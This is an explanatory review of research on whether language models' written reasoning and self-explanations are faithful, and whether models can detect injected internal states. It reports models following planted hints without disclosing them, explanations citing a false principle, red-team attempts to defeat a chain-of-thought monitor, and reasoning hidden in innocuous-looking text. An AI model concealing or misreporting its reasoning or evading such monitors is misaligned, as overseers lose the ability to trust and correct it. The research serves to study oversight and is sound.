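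The researchers began with mathematics problems that each model got wrong in ten attempts out of ten. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, to rule out lucky guesses. The researchers then supplied 131 clues, ranging from a plain statement of the answer to an email exchange in which the reader must solve a riddle and add 4. For each clue, they estimated the probability the model assigned to the correct interpretation without any written reasoning. They classed a clue as trivial if this probability was at least 99 per cent, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was at most 1 per cent. The three clues taken from Anthropic's earlier test were trivial for every model.

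METR also distinguishes strict faithfulness, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, from relaxed faithfulness, which a model can meet by writing out every major step. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2, and then add 7 to get 23. This text credits a dream instead of the clue, so it fails the strict standard, but it meets the relaxed one because a reader can follow every major step to the answer. In 21,272 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B on clues that required a chain of thought, METR found three in which a model plausibly failed even the relaxed standard.

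They also gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem and the other model's reasoning, but not the clue, and had it judge whether there had been one. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue, and about 99 per cent even when the clues were trivial. A chain of thought can thus show that a clue was used without mentioning it, for instance when a correct answer appears after a failed attempt at the problem. But o3 also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the runs without a clue. At these rates, if one run in a thousand involved the behaviour an overseer was looking for, only about one alarm in 40 would be genuine.

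METR's result is strong, but only for a narrow situation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. To check whether models could hide their reasoning if pushed, METR worked with Gray Swan, a company that stress-tests AI models. Gray Swan's experts spent 119 hours on prompts meant to defeat the detector or lower the faithfulness scores. The main results held up under modest attempts of this kind.

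Dhoot and Hao extended the comparison to newer models. They used 60 science questions that each model could usually answer, and planted either a simple hint or one that needed decoding. An encoded hint might state that A = 0, B = 1 and so on, and that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4. Under this code X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and gives option C. For all 11 models, the rate of following a simple hint without disclosing it was higher than the rate of picking the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. For encoded hints, the largest difference was 5 points, and models that did follow one usually wrote out the decoding. As Dhoot and Hao point out, some models may have ignored encoded hints simply because they could not decode them, so the low figure is not evidence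 of candour.

### How the text could become less readable

Overseers who read chains of thought need the text to stay informative, a property researchers call monitorability. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several AI companies, that developers could easily lose it. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the model's text readable, and rewarding pleasant-looking reasoning may teach the model to leave out the parts that look bad. Developers might also adopt designs in which the model reasons in its activations and writes nothing down.

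A second experiment by Dhoot and Hao gives some support to the warning. They compared how well each model decoded a hint when it could write out its reasoning and when it had to answer at once. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply numbers of several digits without writing anything, which most of the other models could not. As models become able to do more tasks this way, fewer tasks require them to write out the steps. The models usually wrote out their decoding even when they did not need to, and concealed it in fewer than 30 per cent of cases for every combination of model and task. Since the tasks do not always require this openness, further training could remove it.

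Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning is useful to an overseer only if people can read it. Young cites research by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that shows no sign of it on the surface. The hint experiments don't rule this out for future models.

Developers can also reward or penalize a model's written reasoning without meaning to. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and gave evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

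### Predicting a model from its explanation

An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced that answer, so trust in it needs some other basis. One proposed test, called counterfactual simulatability, is whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. If a model's explanation for refusing a loan is the applicant's income, an observer should expect it to approve a similar applicant who earns more. An explanation that gives the wrong reason will lead the observer to wrong predictions in such cases, however convincing it sounds.

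The changed inputs must be chosen carefully, because an explanation may not cover all of them. Chen, Zhong and colleagues, who developed the idea for language models in 2024, give the example of a model that decides whether a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. An observer who has read this explanation still cannot predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation did not mention dollar bills. A wrong prediction would result from the observer not knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, rather than from a flaw in the explanation.

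Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this problem by staying close to the original question. They used seven public datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. They turned each row into a short description and a question with two possible answers, such as whether the patient has heart disease. For the changed version, they chose another real row that differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions.

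Eighteen models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five other language models, some from the same families, then served as observers. Each observer saw the original question and the model's answer, and predicted how the model would answer the changed question, once without the explanation and once with it.

The researchers divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

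NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the observers predicted correctly 72.50 per cent of the time without the explanation and 82.05 per cent with it, an increase of 9.55 points. They had been wrong 27.50 per cent of the time without it, so the NSG is 9.55 / 27.50, or 34.7 per cent. An NSG of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, and a negative NSG means that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

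All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, after subtracting the correct ones they made wrong. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 28.4 per cent. Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, but not among the commercial models. Explanations written for the user also predicted behaviour better than the Qwen models' chains of thought, perhaps because they averaged 135 words instead of 722 and focused on what mattered.

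It is less clear how much this shows about self-knowledge. Without the explanations, observers too often expected the answer to change. Qwen3-32B predicted a change in 38.8 per cent of the cases where none occurred, which fell to 20.4 per cent with explanations. Part of the benefit may therefore come from any text that makes the original answer seem firm. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped nearly as much. Better observers also gained less: Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent, which corrects about 23 per cent of its errors rather than a third.

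Some explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, and Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading. This happened in about 6 to 9 per cent of cases for the large and commercial models they list, and in up to 15 per cent for the smallest. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A preference for sparing the women would explain both choices, whereas the stated principle can't explain the decision to swerve.

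The wider pattern does not support the impression from that example that models conceal social bias. In the income task, the explanations were more likely to mislead when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. In the breast cancer task, they misled most when radiation therapy changed, although the tumour's grade had more influence on the answers. The researchers conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task.

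Scores were lowest on the moral dilemmas, averaging 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations scored minus 30.4 per cent on the dilemmas, so an observer would have done better to ignore the explanations. Chance variation in the models' answers accounts for only some of the shortfall. An ideal observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8 per cent, while the model's actual explanations scored 35.6 per cent.

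Mayne and colleagues also argue that their measure should replace planted hints, because better models fall for hints less often and leave nothing to score. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test dedicated to faithful reasoning. Dhoot and Hao's results suggest that planted hints still produce cases to score, since every model they tested followed simple hints more often than chance. Planted hints also reveal particular omissions, whereas simulatability measures how useful the explanations are on average.

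### Whether the explanation drew on the cause

Neither kind of test shows how the model produced its explanation. As Eftekharizadeh points out, a model may use a hint in writing an explanation that doesn't mention it. An explanation that does mention the hint is no better evidence of how it was produced, because the model could find the hint in the prompt and cite it as a likely influence, as any reader might.

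Explanations that predict a model well can have the same gap. A model that had learned how language models generally weigh chest pain and age could write useful explanations of its own diagnoses without using any information about how it reached them. Its explanations would be faithful but not grounded. This makes no difference to someone who only wants to predict the model, until developers retrain it.

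Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, reply by looking inside the model. They use questions that need two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. The answer is Sweden, by way of Ingmar Bergman. After the model has answered and explained itself, a second model picks out the person or thing that the explanation gives as the middle step. The researchers then search the activations from the pass that produced the answer, and count the explanation as faithful if they find that middle step there. For explanations with several concepts, the score is the share of concepts that pass:

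F = (number of concepts in the explanation that the internal test confirms) / (number of concepts in the explanation)

When Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, 68.8 per cent of its explanations passed, compared with 48.4 per cent for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The larger model's explanations passed 60.2 per cent of the time even when its answers were wrong. An explanation can accurately report mistaken reasoning, which is useful to a developer looking for the mistake. However, these models answered only 7 to 22 per cent of the questions correctly, so the results for correct answers come from a small and perhaps unusual subset.

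The method shows that something mentioned in the explanation was present in the model's activations when it answered, which a transcript alone cannot show. It does not fully answer Eftekharizadeh's objection, because finding "Bergman" in the activations does not prove that the model used it to reach "Sweden". Bhan and colleagues have a stricter version for classification tasks, in which they alter the activations for a concept and check whether the answer changes. But even a concept that shaped the answer could reach the explanation by another route, since a model that can identify the director from the film could do so again when writing the explanation.

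So far, there is better evidence that explanations describe real influences than that those influences produced the explanations. Closing that gap would take interventions like Eftekharizadeh's, which did not establish a connection even where the cue could be read from the activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.95).

### Whether faithfulness is the right standard

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that existing tests can measure the faithfulness of self-explanations at all. Most of these tests change the input and watch the output, which they say rests on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but a single language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. The second is that similar inputs lead to similar decisions only if the reasoning is similar,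 but removing a comma can change a model's answer. The third is that separate parts of the input contribute independently, so a tester can remove one and see its effect. But language models often fill the gap from what they learned in training, and may still predict a review's sentiment after a tester deletes every emotional word.

They recommend paying more attention to actionability, which is whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. In medicine, a model might set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's notes, regardless of how the model produced it. Used this way, a self-explanation can be assessed as an argument even if it doesn't accurately describe the model.

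Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The last claim doesn't fit the doctor's case well, because the argument there is useful even if the model never relied on it. It fits better when the action concerns the model itself. A developer who retrains a model to stop it relying on a patient's postcode will waste the effort if the explanation mentioned the postcode but the model never used it.

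Their criticisms of the tests also apply unevenly. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate how much inconsistent answers lowered the scores. They also tried three prompt wordings with Qwen3-32B, which scored between 26.3 and 29.9 per cent on all of them. Their changed questions came from real data and could differ in two features at once, so they did not depend on deleting words or treating each feature separately. These precautions do not cover free-form writing, which has no fixed pair of answers to predict, or models with a reason to hide what they are doing, since nothing in the seven datasets rewarded concealment. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average score may not be enough assurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

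## Tests of whether a model can detect its own internal states

A model that mentions a planted hint may simply have read it in the prompt. To avoid this problem, researchers can change the model's activations while it runs. They then know what change the model could report, and the prompt contains no clue to it. These experiments provide the most direct evidence so far that models can introspect, but follow-up studies have reached different conclusions about how much they show.

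### What a report has to satisfy

Most of this research builds on an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

*Accuracy* means that the description is true. Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 fails here.

*Grounding* requires, as in the date example, that the model's description would change if the state it describes changed. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, fails this requirement if it says so only because its developers trained it to.

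*Internality* means that the state influences the description from inside the model, and not through text the model has already written. If an engineer makes a model obsessed with a topic, the model may report the obsession after a few sentences because its text keeps mentioning the topic, which any reader could also notice.

*Metacognitive representation* means that the model internally represents that it is in a state before it reports that state. Suppose a researcher stimulates the activity that makes a model write "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The report is true and depends on the internal state, but the model could have produced it without representing the fact that it was thinking about love.

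Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which requires the report to use information that nobody could get from the input alone. They argue that an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues fails this condition. In that experiment, Llama was shown sentences labelled according to its own activations, then predicted the labels of new sentences. Its success seemed to show that it knew those activations. But when the labels followed the main pattern of variation in the activations, a simple classifier did at least as well using only the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them.

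Other labels in that experiment came from a classifier trained to recognise descriptions of wrongdoing. Singh and colleagues retrained it on shuffled data, so its labels still came from Llama's activations but no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always guessing the more common label.

The other condition is second-order computation, which means the report has to come from an internal state that represents something about another internal state. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect tampering reliably without representing anything about the model's states. A task also doesn't meet the condition just by drawing on activations, because everything a model does draws on them. A model that classifies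 a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review's sentiment, but people don't call that introspection.

This second condition is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion and is the hardest to test. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for it. Singh and colleagues argue that accuracy alone can never establish it, because a first-order rule and a second-order representation can produce identical reports.

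### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method, concept injection, starts by finding a pattern of activations for a known concept. To get a pattern for bread, he gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records the activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average:

v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread.") − average of h("Tell me about w.") over other words w

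Here h is the vector of recorded activations, a list of thousands of numbers. The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, and leaves a vector specific to bread.

The next step is to add this vector to the activations while the model is processing something else. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, and later layers read from that total. The injection changes the total at one chosen layer:

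h′ = h + α · v(bread)

The number α sets the strength. Lindsey adds the bread pattern at every token from just before the question to the end of the model's reply. The later layers then process the pattern as if the earlier ones had produced it.

Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in some trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In control trials, they use an identical prompt but inject nothing.

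A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported detecting an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text instead of detecting it internally. Asking a yes-or-no question first is meant to test for metacognitive representation, meaning that the model represents its own internal state, because an injected urge to write "bread" does not by itself make the model write "yes".

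### What Claude reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, but this is a best case, using the layer and injection strength that worked best of the many Lindsey tried. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, neither model reported an injected thought.

Weak injections often produced no report, and very strong ones produced garbled text or replies that were entirely about the concept. Sometimes the model denied an injection in a reply that the injection had affected. After Lindsey injected "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

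An injection might simply make "yes" more likely. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also say "yes" as a pretext for writing about bread. Lindsey removed the need for a pretext by inviting it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials. The prompt's explanation of injection mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

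The model might also have mistaken the injected concept for a word in the prompt. To check, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, and asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models he tested scored well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model about its own reply rather than about injections. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the beginning of its reply for it, a technique called prefilling, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it had been an accident. But if he had injected the bread vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it, much as people defended photographs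 they had not chosen. Injecting a different concept was less effective, and injecting the bread vector after the prefilled word had no similar effect.

This suggests that the model checks a word against activations from before the word appeared, instead of judging from the text alone whether it would have written that word. This test is the most natural of Lindsey's, since the model uses information about its earlier state without being asked to introspect. The most effective layer was a little over halfway through the model, earlier than in the detection experiment, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

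Lindsey cautions that the models usually fail these tests, that they never encounter injected vectors in ordinary use, and that a vector may carry meanings other than the intended one. He also notes that when Opus 4.1 wrote that a thought felt like an intrusion, only the detection and the concept's name could be checked, and the rest may be made up. He does not claim that the models are conscious.

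### A default "no" and what overrides it

In the original web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey suggested that a model could detect an injection through a circuit that responds when activations differ from those expected in the context. He added that the circuit must have developed for some other purpose, since the models' training did not involve injection.

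In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for such a circuit in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. With 500 concepts and the most effective settings, Gemma reported an injection in about 39 per cent of injected trials and in no control trials. To find out how Gemma did this, the researchers traced features in an imitation of its MLPs, much as Anthropic had done with Haiku.

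The researchers found a group of "gate" features that push the model towards answering "no". These are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection suppresses them through a much larger group, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection. Some respond to particular concepts, such as one for geological terms that activates when the researchers inject "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal changes of subject. Each contributes a little, and together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to answer "yes".

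To test this account, the researchers gave the leading gate features the values they would have had without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they gave the gates their injected values in a run with no injection, Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Restoring the evidence carriers to their normal values roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as expected if the carriers suppress it.

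The same experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the concept. When the researchers began Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, Gemma named the right concept 57.7 per cent of the time. With the gates back at their normal values, this fell only to 46.2 per cent. Naming is less interesting than detection because adding the bread vector makes a model likely to write "bread" anyway.

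Gemma did not have this ability before it was trained to be an assistant. The earlier version, trained only to continue text, reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training, the ability first appeared with direct preference optimisation. This stage trains the model to make the preferred reply in a pair more probable relative to the other. The subject of the replies made little difference, which fits Lindsey's suggestion that the mechanism is a by-product.

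In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which word had been altered. The model could answer with one of the ten labels or "none", and the researchers scored only the first token of its reply, so the test needed neither a yes-or-no question nor a model to judge the answers. The models tested were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, but on average they picked the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

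Zou and colleagues then traced the answer to attention heads, which work in parallel and each copy information from a different selection of earlier tokens. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affects whether the model names a word or answers "none". One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which word it names. The researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at a second word. The model named the second word in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the first in 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads kept their normal values, the model often answered "none" even if the router heads supplied a location.

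Both studies therefore found a default negative answer that an injection has to override, but they found it in different parts of the model. Macar and colleagues found that MLPs mattered most and that no single attention head was critical. The difference may come from the tasks. A model that has to say which of ten words someone altered must use attention to carry information from that word to the place where it answers. In Gemma's yes-or-no task, the researchers also added the vector at the tokens where the model was answering.

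Macar and colleagues relied on an imitation of Gemma that may miss part of what Gemma does. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random. Their Llama model also wrongly named a word in 37 per cent of trials without an injection.

### Scoring a detector that might always say yes

A model that always says "yes" detects every injection. To expose this, researchers compare the hit rate *H*, the share of injected trials in which the model reports an injection, with the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of control trials in which it does so. One way to combine them, borrowed from experiments on human perception, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

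d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It converts 50 per cent to 0, 84 per cent to about 1, and 16 per cent to about −1. A d′ of zero means the model's reports do not distinguish injected trials from controls.

Another measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen injected trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half:

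AUROC = P(injected > control) + ½ P(injected = control)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. When the only possible scores are "yes" and "no", the formula reduces to (1 + H − F) / 2.

A version of Gemma provides an example. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also taught them to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals. At a moderate injection strength, its hit rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. For the altered model,

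d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.638) − Φ⁻¹(0.073) = 0.35 − (−1.45) ≈ 1.81

AUROC = (1 + 0.638 − 0.073) / 2 ≈ 0.78

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gemma before assistant training, at its best | 41.7% | 42.3% | −0.02 | 0.50 |
| Gemma with refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.78 |

Φ⁻¹ of 100 per cent is infinite, so analysts usually substitute a rate slightly below that. The always-yes model has the same rate in both conditions, so the difference is still zero. Claude's 20 per cent hit rate with no false alarms would give an AUROC of about 0.60, although a hit in Lindsey's experiment also required Claude to name the right concept.

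A good score does not rule out every bias towards "yes", because an injection might itself make that answer more likely. Macar and colleagues report that Victor Godet found this in one Mistral model in 2025. Injections shifted it towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about the injection. But Godet also found that the model could detect injections above chance in a task with no yes-or-no answer. Zou and colleagues' ten-word task supports the same conclusion, since a general bias towards "yes" would not help the model name the right word.

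### Detecting something without knowing what

In 2026, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated concept injection in open models and concluded that detection does not depend on the content of the thought. According to Macar and colleagues' summary of the results, the models could report that something was wrong but often made up what it was. Lindsey had seen something similar in Opus 4.1, which reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials when he injected random vectors at high strength. The words it gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern.

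Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether a model could detect injections without directly accessing its activations. An injected bread vector makes the model predict text about bread, so it gives the actual prompt a low probability. The model could infer from this mismatch that someone has interfered with it. They found evidence that this explains some, but not all, of the behaviour.

A model can therefore correctly report that a concept was injected but name the wrong one. In these cases only part of the reply is grounded, so a correct "yes" is no reason to trust the rest. The two circuits in Gemma make this mistake easy to understand. The mistake does not explain Lindsey's successes, which counted only if the model named the right concept, but those might still combine a general detection signal with the injected concept's ordinary tendency to appear in the text.

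In Lindsey's design, altering the model's activations also makes its state unusual, so a model that succeeds could be detecting either the alteration or the unusual state. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition they called "gaslighting", in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This can make the model's state unusual without anyone altering the activations directly.

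In the version with two possible answers, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey had found in Claude, reporting many of the real injections and rarely reporting one in ordinary control trials. But they also often reported an injection when the researchers had only added the suggestive prompt. A fair test has to offer a better answer for that case, so the researchers next let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no intervention. Llama did little better than chance and chose altered activations too often, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

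In these reports, the models seem to be responding to a general oddity, whatever its source. This does not show that they fail to detect their internal states, because the suggestive prompt does change the activations, as every prompt does. A model that reports something unusual after reading it may be right about its state and wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues similarly note that a system could represent its own states without being able to tell where they came from. They conclude only that success in the two-answer test is not evidence of introspection in the strong sense.

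### A null result from open models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports over 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave the models ordinary questions from twelve benchmarks and altered something inside them, for example by scaling activations, setting them to zero or adding noise. The models then had to say whether their computation had changed. In matched control runs, they answered the same question with nothing altered.

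Two further controls test for explanations that a control run cannot rule out. In one, Ferrara altered the model in a random direction, ideally with the same effect on its output as the main intervention. A model that responded equally to both would be detecting general disruption. In the other, an unaltered copy of the model read only the visible text and tried to tell whether there had been an intervention. A model would have to do better than this copy to show that it was using more than its own text.

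None of the models performed well enough to need these controls. Their reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Ferrara's statistical test puts any advantage over guessing below 0.0015, which is much more informative than failing to find a difference. But this bound comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. The comparison across all eight models used only two questions from each benchmark.

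The interventions left a detectable trace in the models' activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one of the two main models and 75 per cent in the other. At the last layer before the answer, it made no errors on new trials. Ferrara also fine-tuned one model to report this kind of intervention, and it then classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 controls correctly. Counting each perfect 100 as 99.5 gives the d′ of 5.15 that he reports. The fine-tuned model's results show that the test could register correct reports of an intervention.

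Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer every time it was asked whether anything had changed, but its stated confidence was lower after an intervention. That confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Its yes-or-no answers scored 0.5, which is chance, so an overseer who read only those answers would have missed the difference.

Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report, but the probe is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and trained a probe to identify which. Before the model itself had any training, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing, because even a network with random weights carries traces of a disturbance from one place to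 another. The probe's success therefore shows that the intervention had an effect, but not that the model has computed anything about it that it could report.

### Why the studies disagree

Lindsey's largest models sometimes detect injections, while Ferrara's small ones never seem to. Size may contribute to this difference, but it cannot explain all of it. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested, but among his other models, performance did not closely follow capability. In Singh and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 32B reported interventions, while the larger Qwen2.5 72B almost never did. And the models in Zou and colleagues' study were no larger than many of Ferrara's.

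Training affects how models perform on these tests. The results for OLMo and Gemma suggest that preference training gives a model a reliable default answer of "no", and that training it to refuse requests can make that default too strong. Macar and colleagues raised Gemma's detection rate on new concepts by about 75 percentage points, without false alarms, by training a single vector and adding it to the model's activations. Ferrara's models had all had assistant training, but its details differ between companies. A model's low scores may reflect a reluctance to say "yes" more than an inability to detect.

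The type of intervention matters at least as much. A concept vector is a pattern that the model might have produced itself, whereas setting activations to zero or scaling them up need not produce a pattern that corresponds to any thought. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors to produce any reports, and even then produced few. In Zou and colleagues' task, the models located random vectors less often than they would have by guessing. The location of the intervention can matter just as much. Rubin and colleagues report that OLMo identified the altered sentence in 89.6 per cent of trials when they made the change at the first layer, but in 37.7 per cent when they made a change of the same relative size six layers later.

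Prompt wording could account for much of the remaining difference. Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of their prompt, and one that required a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, though not in the much larger Qwen3 235B. Ferrara's system prompt told every model to return only a structured data object, and his models were all smaller than Gemma 3 27B. He also had the models always choose their most probable answer, so an intervention that raised the probability of "yes" from 1 to 40 per cent would leave the answer at "no". Macar and colleagues also describe a study by Pearson-Vogel and others, in which including accurate information about introspection in the prompt raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent.

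Differences in the intervention and the prompt are therefore the most likely reasons for the gap between Lindsey's result and Ferrara's, although no experiment described here varied them one at a time with the same model. Outsiders cannot run Ferrara's controls on Claude because Anthropic does not release the weights. Ferrara's result is good evidence that users should not expect a small model to report changes of this kind when asked in this way, but it is much weaker evidence about concept injection in large models.

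None of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026. Lindsey ran his experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others used open models. His results depended on training as well as capability, so they can't be safely extrapolated from Opus 4.1 to its successors.

### Whether detecting an anomaly is enough

Singh and colleagues treat general sensitivity to irregularity as an alternative to introspection, but Zou and colleagues reply that it can be one form of it. By Lindsey's criteria, a model introspects if its report of an internal change is accurate, depends on that change, does not come from the model reading its own text, and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. These criteria don't require the model to identify what caused the change. A person who says she feels dizzy is reporting on her own state even if she can't tell whether hunger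 or a fever is the cause.

Their evidence on the last criterion comes from the gate heads. Supplying the location to the router heads was not enough to produce a report, because the gate heads also had to register that something had changed. If the model translated the injected signal directly into an answer, the location should have been enough. Macar and colleagues' circuit supports the same reading, since many kinds of evidence feed into a smaller group of features that control whether the model answers "no".

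Singh and colleagues' alarm rule is still a problem for this reply. A rule that combines thousands of weak signals and opens a gate when their total is high enough is more complicated than one that checks the size of the activations, but it might not represent the model's state any better. Which side is right depends partly on how introspection is defined. Some philosophers require a state that represents another state, while others hold that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand other people. Singh and colleagues say their criticism applies only to claims of introspection in the first sense.

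On either definition, the ability is narrow. An injected concept stands out because it does not fit the context, so a circuit that detects poor fit has nothing to detect when the model is working normally. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it estimates the size of the answer and uses a table of last digits, and both fit the context. Even a perfect detector of injected thoughts would find nothing wrong, and the model could still explain, incorrectly, that it had carried the 1.

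## Whether a model knows itself better than an outside observer does

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate privileged access, one of Singh and colleagues' two conditions for introspection. A hungry person can tell that she is hungry without watching her own behavior, while other people have to infer it from what she says and does. If a language model has no such inside information, an overseer could learn about it just as well by asking a different model.

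Morris and colleagues tested people's self-knowledge by comparing them with bystanders. Researchers can control this comparison more easily with language models, because they can decide what the outside observer learns.

### Training an outsider on the same facts

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the test that later researchers argue over. They gave a model, A, many prompts and recorded its answers. They then turned these into questions about hypothetical cases, such as what the second character of A's output would be if it received a certain prompt. They fine-tuned (further trained) both A and a different model, B, on the same subset of these questions with the correct answers, then asked both about new prompts. Since both models received the same training about A, any advantage A has in predicting itself must come from something other than that training.

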